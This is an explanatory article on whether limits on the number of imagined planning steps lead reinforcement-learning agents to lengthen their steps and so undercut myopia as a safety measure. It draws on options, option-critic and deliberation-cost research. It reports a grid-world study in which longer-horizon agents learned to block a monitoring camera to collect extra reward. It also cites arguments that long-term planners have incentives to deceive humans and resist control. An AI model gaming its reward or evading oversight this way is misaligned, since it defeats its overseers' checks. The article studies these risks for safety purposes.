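# Do limits on planning steps push AI agents to take longer steps?

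## What is a step cap, and what counts as one step?

Many AI agents plan by trying out courses of action in a model of their surroundings, then carrying out the one with the best predicted result. A step cap is a fixed limit on how many steps each imagined course of action can contain. People concerned with AI safety are interested in such limits because an agent that looks only a short way ahead seems less likely to spend months or years preparing something nobody wanted.

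A step has no natural length, however. If the agent can learn how much time one step covers, a cap on the number of steps might push it towards longer ones, and it could still look as far ahead as before. The answer to whether this happens depends partly on definitions that researchers do not always distinguish, and partly on experiments that were mostly run for other purposes.

### Agents, models and plans

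Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) describe in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Time passes in discrete ticks. At each tick, the agent perceives the state of its environment and chooses a basic action. One tick later, the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A primitive step is one tick and the basic action the agent takes in it.

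The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives fifty ticks after the next one counts for about half a percent of its face value. At γ = 0.99 it still counts for about 60 percent. The discount factor therefore fixes the objective horizon, meaning how far into the future rewards still count noticeably in what the agent learns to maximise. (For agents whose decisions last many ticks, it also matters whether the discount applies per tick or per decision.)

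Planning here means using a model of the environment to work out how good states and actions are, and improving the agent's behaviour accordingly. The simplest model covers one tick. Given a state and an action, it supplies the probabilities of the possible next states and the expected reward. To look two ticks ahead, the agent feeds a predicted state back into the model. *World Models* (2026), a survey, groups some current methods under "imagination-based planning". In these methods, the agent runs several candidate sequences of actions through a learned model over some horizon H and scores the results with a reward predictor and a value function. Each application of the model is one imagined step. At the last state of the plan, the agent adds the value function's learned estimate of all later reward, often called a leaf value.

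A step cap in its barest form appears in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020). Stripped of that paper's extra notation, the rule for an agent that looks n steps ahead is

$$V_0(s) = 0, \qquad V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, s') + \gamma V_n(s')\big].$$

Here P is the agent's model and R is the reward. The value of a state with n + 1 steps of lookahead is the best available combination of immediate reward and the value of the next state with n steps of lookahead. At zero steps the recursion stops with a value of zero, so the planner ignores any reward that arrives after step n. The limit's purpose in that paper was to let the agent find its next action in a finite amount of time and space. If the recursion had ended with a leaf value that summarized later rewards in a single number, the planner could have taken those rewards into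 account under the same cap.

### Steps that last longer than one tick

People rarely plan in basic actions. Sutton and colleagues gave the example of a traveller who decides whether to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, then how to get a taxi, all the way down to the muscle contractions that lift a telephone receiver. To let an agent work at several of these levels they introduced options, which are temporally extended actions. An option has three parts:

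- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy, the rule that picks basic actions while the option runs;
- a termination function, written β(s), the probability that the option stops in state s.

The paper's example of an option is opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. While the option runs, the environment still moves one tick at a time. At each tick, the policy picks an action, the environment enters a new state s, and the option either ends there, with probability β(s), or continues. A basic action is an option that always stops after one tick.

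Under call-and-return execution, an agent follows its chosen option until the option ends, and only then chooses again. This is a convention, and Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can do better by breaking off an option midway when its plan shows a better choice.

The termination function controls how long options last. An option runs for ten ticks on average if β is 0.1 in every state, and for fifty if β is 0.02. A designer can set β by hand or leave it to training. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the common choice is a smooth curve whose parameters the agent can adjust, though some systems use fixed stopping rules or learn a distribution of durations directly. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) builds on the finding that agents can learn whole options from reward alone. It adds a deliberation cost, a penalty for each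 new choice, as a criterion for which options are worth learning.

An agent can also plan with options, but it needs a model that predicts where each option will end and how much reward it will bring on the way. The agent can then chain these predictions together. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, the appeal is longer-range planning, because a one-tick model must run many times to reach a distant state and its errors compound with each run.

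A jumpy world model is a learned model that directly predicts the state many primitive steps ahead, without producing the states in between. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) built one that takes the timescale as an input, so the same model can make short or long jumps. Their paper, *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, credits the term to a 2024 work by Murphy.

With models like these, the number of steps in a plan no longer determines by itself how far ahead the plan looks. Suppose a robot's clock ticks ten times a second and its designers cap its plans at five imagined steps. If its model predicts one tick per step, the plan's reach, meaning the distance in primitive steps to its last state, is five ticks, or half a second. If each step is instead an option that lasts thirty ticks, such as opening a door, the same cap allows a reach of 150 ticks, or fifteen seconds.

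*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in the section *Planning Horizon*, defines a finite horizon planner as an agent that looks ahead a fixed number of "stages", which leaves room for stages of different lengths. Its example is a doctor who plans for two stages, a test and then a treatment. These would still count as two stages if the test took an hour and the treatment took a month.

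### Why anyone would want a short-sighted agent

The case for short lookahead starts from the worry that long-term planning is dangerous. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that agents that plan over the long term have an incentive to deceive humans and thwart human control. They thought testing was unlikely to reveal these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents, and proposed that developers should not be permitted to build such agents. In *Position*, Osogami (2025) reached the related conclusion that regulators should look at the sequences of actions an agent takes on its own, because the computing power used to train it is a poor guide to the danger.

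The milder alternative is to build short-sighted agents, usually called myopic. Dakara and abramdemski list "reduced instrumental incentives" among the properties of such agents in their reference entry on myopia. Money, influence and protection from being switched off help with almost any long-term goal, but they are much less useful to an agent that cares about nothing beyond the next few moments.

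*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a short time horizon agent that acts for an unlimited time but plans only N time steps ahead whenever it chooses an action. Holtman gave three reasons for this design. First, the agent will never put effort into new capabilities that would help it only after more than N steps, which makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret. Second, mistakes in the reward function about the far future have no immediate safety implications. Third, human opponents could exploit the agent's short planning horizon in an all-out fight.

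All three reasons are about time. In Holtman's design, a planning step and a time step are the same thing, so limiting one limits the other. If a planning step could cover a hundred time steps, the first two reasons would be much weaker. The third could fail in a worse way, because opponents who relied on the agent's short planning horizon would be wrong about how far ahead it could plan.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that shorter horizons prevent certain kinds of misbehaviour. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied a small grid world in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a block goes in, but an agent that first parks a block in front of the camera can push both blocks in and score twice. The researchers gave their agents an approval signal, which scored how promising each move looked, and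 varied how many steps ahead the agents optimised. The agent that optimised a single step did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval signal noisier, though, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, so designers will sometimes have legitimate reasons to extend the horizon.

These grid-world agents were built using value iteration, which computes the worth of each state by repeatedly looking one tick ahead. The limit on the horizon therefore worked much like a step cap, but it could not have produced longer steps because every step was one move on the grid.

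Elsewhere in the same work, a step is broader. Farquhar and colleagues define it as bounded by a reward or by a response from the environment that the agent could take into account. In their programming task, writing ten test cases was one step, and writing the program was another. Their method cannot stop misbehaviour that fits inside a single step, so they advise designers to shrink the step to "the largest unit that they can evaluate accurately". In their scheme, the designers set the step size, and it stays fixed.

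How far ahead an agent plans also differs from how long it keeps acting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) covers the latter. During limited internal use of a model meant for long-running tasks, the company saw failures that its earlier evaluations had missed, and it suspended access. Because the model kept working for longer, it had more opportunities to do something unwanted. A step cap would not help much with that, because an agent can keep making and carrying out short plans for weeks.

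### What a limit on planning leaves alone

Alignment researchers have argued online over a simpler proposal, which is to tell the agent to maximise the money in a bank account until one day from now and then shut itself down. Supporters expect this agent to do less damage, since gaining power or resisting shutdown would help it less over a day than over a decade. Because the limit is on time, the agent could not get round it by taking longer steps, as it might with a step cap.

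It drew several objections anyway. One is that the safe horizon depends on how capable the agent is, and a very capable one might do great damage within hours. Another is that the owner will want a fresh copy of the agent tomorrow, and the copies might learn to set up profitable situations for one another. (Others doubted this, because today's agent gains nothing by helping tomorrow's.)

The reply most relevant to step caps is that engineers know how to limit the horizon of a system's explicit planner, but that this does not stop other parts of the system from planning. The example was GPT-3, an early large language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its formal horizon is one token, but it probably learns to plan ahead internally because some idea of where the sentence is going helps it predict the next word. A sceptic suggested testing for this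 by scattering long runs of a made-up word through the training text and checking whether the model starts predicting that word too often, which would make its current prediction worse but later ones easier. He expected GPT-3 not to do this, because nothing in its training lets future success influence present output. The answer was that the training data could create pressure to plan even if the training rule does not. For example, a model that learns to predict the moves of a chess program that searches ahead will be under pressure to reproduce some of that search.

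Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this point. They say agents with short-sighted training can still behave coherently over longer stretches, just as language models write coherent paragraphs.

When an agent plans with options, a step cap limits how many options the planner may chain together. It does not constrain the policy inside each option, which may have been trained with a much longer horizon, or the leaf value, which estimates the value of the state where planning stops. If that estimate perfectly matched what an unlimited planner would compute, the capped agent would make the same choices as the unlimited one.

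### The argument in five premises

The suspicion that step caps encourage longer steps can now be set out in order.

1. The cap counts imagined steps and not the time they cover.
2. The agent can learn how long a step is.
3. Outcomes too distant for a plan made of short steps carry reward that counts in training.
4. So training under the cap favours longer steps.
5. So the agent's reach returns to roughly what it was without the cap.

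Searches of preprints found no paper that makes this whole argument, though a blog or forum post may well have done so. Two papers cover parts of it. *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning* (2020) sets a hard limit on the number of switches between options so that the agent stays with each one for longer. *PACE* (2026) trains a vision-language model to choose how many moves to make before it looks again and replans, and rewards it for finishing within a limited number of decisions. A step cap differs from both because it limits the steps that an agent imagines, not the decisions that it carries out.

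Premise 1 is a definition that designers can reject. If they ruled instead that no plan may extend beyond a hundred ticks, the argument would fail at this premise. Premise 2 describes a design, so anyone can check it by inspecting the system. It holds for agents with learned termination functions but not for Holtman's agent.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on what the designers train for. Even if the planner ignores everything after its last step, as in the recursion above, distant reward can still affect the length of steps if training scores the agent on a whole long episode. It can't if the entire training process counts only near-term reward.

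Premise 5 is partly arithmetic, because a plan's reach is the sum of the lengths of its steps. It takes evidence to determine whether the steps grow enough to make up for the cap and whether the agent's predictions are any good at that distance.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least direct support. The search found no experiment in which an agent learned how long to make its steps while planning under a hard cap on the number of imagined steps. The premise is also weaker when the agent has a good leaf value (an estimate of the reward after its last imagined step), because it then gains less from looking further ahead.

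## Why would a limit on the number of steps reward longer ones?

A small invented example shows how training under a step cap could favour longer steps, and what would prevent that effect. Nobody has run it as an experiment.

### A corridor with two rewards

An agent starts at the beginning of a corridor 24 cells long and can move forward one cell per tick. Cell 3 holds a reward of 1, and cell 24 holds a reward of 10. The agent can walk past the first reward, but taking either one ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted, so 10 later is worth more than 1 now.

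The agent has an accurate model and may imagine at most four steps. Each step covers k cells, where k divides 24 evenly, and the agent can cut a step short to pick up a reward. It has no leaf value, so a reward beyond the end of its plan doesn't affect what it does.

With k = 1, the plan reaches cell 4, and the agent takes the smaller reward. It does the same with k = 2, 3 or 4, when the plan reaches cell 8, 12 or 16. With k = 6, four steps reach cell 24, and the agent goes for the larger reward without exceeding the cap.

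So far long steps are free, and k = 24 works as well as k = 6. Real agents usually pay something for long steps, because they react less often. Suppose, then, that a disturbance occurs at each tick with probability q. If the agent is making a decision at that tick, it corrects the disturbance at no cost. If it is in the middle of a jump, the disturbance ruins the attempt and the agent gets nothing. Crossing the corridor takes 24/k decisions, which leaves 24 − 24/k ticks unprotected, so the chance of success is

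$$(1-q)^{\,24-24/k}.$$

The table gives the best expected reward at each step length under a cap of four.

| Cells per step (k) | Cells within reach | Best expected reward, q = 0.02 | Best expected reward, q = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 (near) | 1.00 (near) |
| 2 | 8 | 0.98 (near) | 0.85 (near) |
| 3 | 12 | 0.96 (near) | 0.72 (near) |
| 4 | 16 | 0.96 (near) | 0.72 (near) |
| 6 | 24 | 6.68 (far) | 0.72 (near) |
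| 8 | 24 | 6.54 (far) | 0.72 (near) |
| 12 | 24 | 6.41 (far) | 0.72 (near) |
| 24 | 24 | 6.28 (far) | 0.72 (near) |

When q = 0.02, the best choice without a cap would be k = 1, because the agent could then decide at every tick and collect the 10 for certain. The cap raises the best choice to k = 6. The agent then loses a third of its expected reward but still looks 24 cells ahead.

The best step is also the shortest one that reaches the larger reward. Steps of 12 or 24 cells would reach it too, but they leave more ticks unprotected. If real agents behave like this one, their steps should grow only until the plan covers whatever is worth reaching.

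Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *When to Sense and Control?*, studied a similar trade-off for actions an agent carries out. Their agents chose both an action and how long to hold it, sometimes under a hard limit on the number of interactions with the environment. The researchers expected an agent to act as often as it could without such a limit or a penalty for each interaction. With a limit of five interactions, an agent controlling a simulated pendulum still solved its task. Spacing the interactions unevenly worked better than spacing them evenly, especially when the limit was low.

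### When the cap works

At q = 0.15, however, the larger reward is worth only about 0.39 to an agent with six-cell steps, so the agent takes the smaller one. It would do even better with one-cell steps. Here the cap works as its designers intended. Under a cap of four, the result changes at a disturbance rate of about 11 percent per tick.

Similarly, when Treven and colleagues penalized each interaction and made the environment noisier, their agents generally interacted more often.

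Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more general measure of what an agent loses by acting without looking. They considered agents that repeat one action for d ticks before they observe the environment again, and defined the "price of inertia" as

$$\Delta = \max_{s,a}\big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a^2)\big].$$

The first term is the expected long-term reward if the agent takes action a once in state s and then acts optimally. The second is that reward if the agent must take a twice before acting optimally. The price of inertia is therefore the most expected reward the agent can lose by being forced to repeat an action once. It is high in tasks where one wrong move is fatal, and long steps are a bad idea in those tasks whatever the limit on the number of steps.

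The same paper gives a reason why long steps might be useful even without a cap. Deciding less often can make a task easier to learn because it involves fewer decisions, and earlier researchers had found that agents for some Atari games did better when they skipped as many as 180 frames between observations. So if an agent's steps get longer while it trains under a cap, the cap may not be the cause. Researchers would need to train the same agent without the cap to find out.

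The corridor's formula may also favor long steps too much, because it treats every unprotected tick as equally risky. That assumption failed in the two puzzle tasks used to test *PACE*, the vision-language model that chooses how many moves to make before looking again. The chance of staying on an optimal path over many moves was lower than the single-move success rate raised to the power of the number of moves. If errors accumulate in the same way inside a learned model's long predictions, they will discourage long steps more than they do in the corridor. A good leaf value would also discourage them.

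### Tightening the cap

A designer who finds that an agent is looking too far ahead might respond by lowering the cap. In the corridor this makes the steps longer. Under a cap of N steps, the shortest step that reaches the larger reward covers 24/N cells, and the reward is then worth

$$10\,(1-q)^{\,24-N}.$$

At q = 0.02, a cap of four steps leads the agent to take six-cell steps, with an expected reward of 6.68. A cap of two leads to twelve-cell steps and an expected reward of 6.41, and a cap of one leads to a single 24-cell jump and an expected reward of 6.28. The agent covers 24 cells in each case. Removing a step from the cap lowers the agent's expected reward by only another 2 percent, which is far too little to make the smaller reward attractive, but it also leaves the agent fewer chances to correct its course.

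Tightening the cap helps a little when the disturbance rate is already close to the tipping point. With a cap of one or two, the agent gives up the larger reward once the rate passes roughly 10.4 percent, compared with 10.9 percent under a cap of four.

This result depends on long steps being available. If the designers ruled out steps longer than six cells, a cap of two steps would limit the plan to twelve cells, and no amount of training could extend it.

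### Why training might never find the longer step

Even if longer steps would earn more reward, the agent still has to learn to take them. Most machine learning works by gradient, making small changes to the system's settings in whichever direction improves its score. In the corridor, small changes don't improve the score of an agent that starts with one-cell steps. At q = 0.02, moving from k = 1 to k = 2 lowers its expected reward from 1.00 to 0.98, and moving to k = 3 lowers it again. With no disturbances, the expected reward would stay flat up to k = 4 and then jump to 10 at k = 6.

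This threshold would be less of an obstacle if step length were random, as it is when an option has a termination function. Suppose each step in the corridor has a fixed chance of ending at every cell. Four steps would cover 24 cells in about one of every 4,096 plans if steps averaged two cells, and in about one of every 38 if they averaged three. An agent already near the threshold would therefore find the larger reward fairly often, while one that started well below it would almost never find it.

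Rewards at many distances would help more. If we add a reward of 2 at cell 8, 3 at cell 12 and 4 at cell 16, again with q = 0.02, an agent taking steps of one, two, three, four or six cells can expect a reward of about 1.00, 1.84, 2.55, 3.14 or 6.68, respectively. Each increase in step length raises the expected reward, so a gradient learner could follow the improvements up to six-cell steps. Many real tasks are probably more like this, since an agent that sees slightly further can often do slightly better.

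### Two conditions on the system

For training under a cap to lengthen the steps, two things must be true of the system:

- the step length must be trainable;
- the training signal for step length must depend on how well the capped planner performs.

Many current systems fail one of these two conditions. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) uses a planner that looks ahead five steps of five actions each, or 25 ticks in total. It fixes both numbers for all four of its tasks, so training could not have changed the step length.

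The second condition is easier to overlook, because a model can learn to make jumps of many lengths without learning which length to use. Du, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond the Next Step*, 2026) trained a world model to predict the state after one to five blocks of actions. They drew the length of each jump at random from a range that widened on a fixed schedule, and trained the model to reduce its prediction error. A planner's later success at a task using the model affected neither the jump lengths nor the training. Ren, Gu and colleagues (*FlexiWorld*, 2026) also divided their training data into jumps of random length. They trained their system to predict states accurately and to imitate expert actions, and left users to choose the jump length when planning.

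*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this common separation "objective mismatch". A model is trained to predict well and then used to collect reward, but predicting well does not guarantee high reward. When a model is trained this way, a cap on imagined steps cannot affect step length through the model's own training.

But designers have reasons to remove the mismatch. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) proposed training the model and the policy on a single objective, so that improvements to either raise a lower bound on the agent's expected reward. The paper did not study step length. If someone made step length trainable in such a system, and the reward came from a planner with a cap on the number of steps, both conditions would hold.

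Both already hold for some systems that limit the decisions an agent carries out. In *PACE*, the reward for finishing within the limit trained the part of the model that chooses how many actions to take at a time. On one group of text-based science tasks, the trained model chose eight actions, the longest option on its menu, in 82.9 percent of its decisions. That fits the corridor's logic, but it does not show that the limit was responsible. A better test would be to train the same model under several limits and see whether tighter ones produced longer runs of actions. (A limit on decisions is also closely related to a price on each one, which several groups have studied with options.)

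### Selection by designers and outer loops

The step length can also change without the agent learning anything about it, since a designer might train several versions of an agent with different step lengths and keep the one that scores best. In the corridor, anyone who tried all eight values of k at q = 0.02 would pick k = 6. The drop in reward between k = 1 and k = 4 would not matter, because the designer compares the results directly and doesn't have to go through the poor values to reach the good one.

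In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) built an agent that plans in a learned model. They had it repeat each action a set number of times, partly so that it could plan with fewer steps. According to *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019), Hafner and colleagues tuned that number separately for each environment. When several values were tested on the 2019 paper's own agent, the earlier choices were not always best. For example, on a simulated walking task, taking each action once worked better than taking it twice.

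Du and colleagues also selected by score, but after training. They tried several schedules, or ways of dividing a plan into jumps, and reported the best one for each task and goal distance. On a navigation task with the goal 100 ticks away, the best schedule succeeded 68 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model that made only single-block predictions. No schedule was best for every task and distance. Every schedule divided the same 25-tick plan, so selection could change how many predictions the planner made but not how far ahead it planned.

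Under a cap on the number of predictions, the same kind of selection could let plans reach further. Ren and colleagues found that doubling the length of each jump, from five actions to ten, made planning about 1.3 times faster for distant goals, with a similar average success rate. They kept the length of the plan constant and so needed fewer predictions. If they had kept the number of predictions constant instead, each plan would have covered twice the distance.

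Automated selection can work in the same way, and some evidence suggests that it brings out long-term behaviour that ordinary training does not. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a game in which an agent could "cooperate" with its future self by giving up half a point now to gain one point in the next round. They trained agents with a discount factor of zero, so that only the current reward counted. With a standard gradient method, the agents almost never learned to cooperate.

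The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth. With this change, the agents often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent. Even without the replacement step, short-sighted training did not always prevent cooperation. Under Q-learning, another standard method, the agents cooperated most of the time in three of five runs.

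These were toy games, and none involved step length, but they suggest that checking an agent's own training rule is not enough. A step cap could have no effect on step length during training and still lead to longer steps if an engineer or an automated search kept whichever version scored highest under the cap.

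## What did option-critic agents do when each decision carried a cost?

Several groups have penalized agents for each new decision and recorded what happened to the agents' options. Most of this work builds on option-critic, a gradient-based method for learning options that Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016). Earlier researchers had mostly looked for useful subgoals and then trained an option to reach each one. With option-critic, the designer only sets the number of options. The agent learns the rest from the task's reward, including the policy inside each option, the termination functions, and the policy that chooses among options.

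These experiments can show whether an agent that learns its own option durations makes them longer when each decision carries a penalty. They don't directly test caps on imagined steps, because the agents did not plan.

### How option-critic learns when to stop

The critic is the part of the agent that estimates values. It keeps track of two of them. Q(s, o) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it is running option o. V(s) is what it can expect if it makes a fresh choice in s. The difference between them is called the advantage:

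$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s).$$

Suppose the agent is running option o and arrives in state s′. With probability β(s′, o) the option stops there, and the agent's prospects are worth V(s′). Otherwise the option continues, and they are worth Q(s′, o). The value of arriving is therefore

$$U(o,s') = (1-\beta)\,Q(s',o) + \beta\,V(s') = Q(s',o) - \beta(s',o)\,A(s',o).$$

Training changes the parameters of β, written ϑ, in whichever direction raises the expected reward. A small change in β at s′ changes the value of arriving there by −A(s′, o) times the change in β. The same parameters also affect where options stop later on, which adds a term of the same form for every later state. The full gradient is the sum of all these terms:

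$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \vartheta} = -\sum_{s',\,o} \mu(s',o)\,\frac{\partial \beta(s',o)}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s',o).$$

J is the expected discounted reward, and μ measures how often the agent arrives in s′ with option o running, with later arrivals counting for less.

Training makes an option more likely to stop where choosing again is worth more than continuing, and less likely where it is worth less. If continuing is worth 4.99 and choosing again is worth 5.00, the advantage of continuing is −0.01, so training raises the probability of stopping. Even a gap this small raises it, though a larger one would raise it faster.

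Bacon and colleagues first tested the method on a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. After 1,000 episodes they moved the goal, and the agents with options recovered faster than those without. Options were most likely to stop near the doorways, although nobody had told the agents that doorways mattered. The researchers then trained agents with eight options on four Atari games, but the options tended to get shorter as training went on.

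### Why options shrink when decisions are free

Bacon and colleagues had expected training to shorten the options, because an agent can solve any Markov decision process optimally with basic actions alone. This explains why long options are unnecessary, but not why training would shorten them.

Liu and Jing (2026) gave an explanation in *When Do Options Help?*. In the version of option-critic they studied, V(s) is the value of the best option available in s. No option can be worth more than the best one, so the current option's advantage is zero if it is the best and negative otherwise. The update can therefore raise the probability of stopping but never lower it.

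This argument is exact only if V is the value of the best option. If V is an average over the options the agent might choose, a better-than-average option has a positive advantage, and training can lengthen it. In *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017) used agents that chose among options at random with learned probabilities, yet they also described options as tending to disappear when agents learn them purely for reward. Errors in the value estimates may be part of the reason. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *The Termination Critic* that these errors often make another option look better for a moment, which gives the agent a reason to stop the current one.

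Liu and Jing also proved some results about the rule that this training moves toward, under which the agent continues an option only if it is worth strictly more than a fresh choice. If the agent uses the same value estimates to choose options and to stop them, this rule stops every option at every tick, so learning when to stop achieves no more than fixing β at 1.

The stopping rule can do harm in the other case they considered, where the agent sometimes tries an option that looks worse, to learn more about it, but the rule relies on the raw estimates. In their example, a good option gives a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time and nothing otherwise, and a bad one always gives 0.5. The agent begins by trying each option twice. With probability one in sixteen, both tries of the good option give nothing, and the stopping rule then blocks every later attempt to try it.

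With the learned rule, the expected loss after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64 compared with always choosing the good option. An agent that stops at every step loses at most about 64 ln T + 2. The first bound exceeds the second only after roughly 44,000 steps, and Liu and Jing gave another example in which the learned rule does better. Their theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that the learned rule helps, but it can still help in some cases. The drift towards one-tick options also has exceptions, since the unlucky agent in the theorem's example stays with a bad option forever.

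The experiments returned to the four-room grid, with 350 training runs for each setting. In some experiments, every option had to stop after one tick, so none lasted longer than a basic action. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal in a version of the task where every move carries a penalty of 1.

| Number of options | Learned termination | Forced stop at every tick |
|---|---|---|
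| 1 | 962 | 963 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 |
| 8 | 117 | 122 |

Adding options helped about as much when each lasted only one tick as when agents learned when to end them. Learned termination did make a difference with the original reward, which the agent receives only at the goal. Across five versions of the grid, agents with learned termination took 12 to 24 percent fewer steps than agents with one-tick options when they had two options, and 11 to 37 percent more when they had eight.

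Liu and Jing found that extra options helped by compensating for poor exploration. The policies inside the options explored so little that they often settled on a wrong action early in training and never recovered. In one version of the grid, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59 percent of states. Adding options did not improve any single option, but it made it less likely that all of them would be wrong in the same state. With eight options, this happened in only 4 percent of states. Once the researchers made the inner policies explore more, a single option could solve the task.

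When decisions carry no cost, an agent seems to gain little from long options, and training usually shortens them. If options get longer when decisions do carry a cost, the ordinary pursuit of reward is therefore probably not the cause.

### From a limit on decisions to a price

Harb and colleagues, who introduced the deliberation cost, actually started from a limit. They wanted an agent to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost of deliberation at or below some level k:

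$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\theta(s,o)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_\theta(s,o)\big] \le k.$$

θ stands for everything the agent learns, and the averages are over its possible starting states and options. D is the expected total cost of switching, with later switches discounted. The cost at each tick is γβ, so D is essentially a discounted count of decisions. If β is the same everywhere, D equals γβ/(1 − γ), which is 99β when γ = 0.99. A limit of k = 9.9 would then require β to be at most 0.1, so options would have to last at least ten ticks on average.

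That is quite close to a step cap, except that it limits decisions the agent really makes. But solving such a problem generally requires linear programming, which is expensive and does not suit agents that learn from experience without a model. Harb and colleagues therefore replaced the limit with a price η on each unit of switching cost:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\theta(s,o) - \eta\,D_\theta(s,o)\big].$$

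This is the same as giving the agent an ordinary task in which every switch subtracts a little from its reward. The derivation above still works, with one change. The value of arriving in s′ becomes

$$Q(s',o) - \beta(s',o)\,\big(A(s',o) + \eta\big),$$

and every A in the gradient becomes A + η.

The agent therefore learns to stay with an option unless a fresh choice is better by more than η. For example, when η = 0.02 and a fresh choice is worth 5.00, an option worth 4.99 has A + η = +0.01, so training now makes it less likely to stop. An option worth 4.95 has A + η = −0.03, so training still makes it more likely to stop.

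The margin also removes the obstacle that Liu and Jing identified, because A + η can be positive even if A cannot. They regarded such costs as a stopgap that keeps options from shrinking without removing the reason they shrink. Their theorems do not cover agents with a cost, because the cost changes the agent's objective, and they left open whether anyone could prove that it helps.

Longer options spread the price over more ticks. If an option continues with probability κ at each tick, its discounted duration is

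$$d = \frac{1}{1-\gamma\kappa},$$

and the average cost per tick is η/d. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, the discounted duration is about 9.2, and a cost of 0.02 per decision falls to about 0.0022 per tick. An option that always stops after one tick pays the full 0.02.

Lengthening options from one tick to an average of ten reduces the cost by about 0.018 per tick. Raising κ to 0.98, which lengthens them to an average of fifty ticks, reduces it by only another 0.0016, to about 0.0006 per tick.

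Harb and colleagues used two versions of the cost, which differ in a second discount factor, λ. When λ = γ, the agent's value estimates include the cost of all the switches it expects to make later. When λ = 0, they include only the cost of the immediate switch. These estimates are easier to learn, but they don't account for later switches that switching now might avoid.

### The Atari results

The researchers trained agents on four Atari games for up to 80 million frames, with penalties from 0 to 0.03 per decision. The agents saw only the screen and repeated each basic action four times, so even a one-tick option covered several moves in the game.

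Without a penalty for each decision, the average probability of stopping an option rose quickly to 100 percent, and every option lasted a single time step. Larger penalties lowered this probability, but by different amounts in different games, because the penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the rewards. A game with many large rewards needs a larger penalty for the same effect.

The options became longer, but not everywhere. In Amidar, the player has to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. An agent penalized for each decision kept to one option along a stretch of path and chose again at certain intersections, where it had to decide which way to go.

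The table shows the final scores.

| Price per switch (η) | Later switches counted? | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.010 | No (λ = 0) | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.020 | No (λ = 0) | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.030 | No (λ = 0) | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| 0.005 | Yes (λ = γ) | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| 0.010 | Yes (λ = γ) | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
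| 0.015 | Yes (λ = γ) | 650 | 3,500 | 416 | 14,275 |
| 0.020 | Yes (λ = γ) | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| 0.025 | Yes (λ = γ) | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| 0.030 | Yes (λ = γ) | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

When λ = 0, scores in all four games rose as the penalty on each decision increased to 0.02, then fell when it reached 0.03. The drop was 3 percent in Amidar, 16 percent in Breakout, 33 percent in Hero and 44 percent in Asterix. At 0.03, the Breakout agent scored lower than it had with no penalty.

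This looks like the trade-off in the corridor, where longer steps give the agent fewer chances to react. But the table has only one score for each setting and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. The results for λ = γ suggest the scores vary a lot. In Asterix, for example, the score was 700 at a penalty of 0.01, 8,700 at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.03. The decline at 0.03 is therefore consistent with the idea that options can become too long, but it doesn't establish it.

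The effect on option length is much clearer, because the agents compared had the same design and played the same games, with and without a penalty for each decision. This comparison is good evidence that penalizing decisions can make an agent's learned options longer.

### The same cost in other systems

Klissarov and colleagues applied the cost to simulated robots that learn to walk and hop. They gave each agent two options and compared it with an agent that had none. Options with a deliberation cost improved scores on most tasks, but scores did not rise in proportion to the cost, which the researchers had to set by hand. On the standard tasks, the agents used one option to gain momentum at the start of an episode and then never used it again. The benefit was clearest for a hopping robot with slippery blocks in its path, a task that only the agents with options solved.

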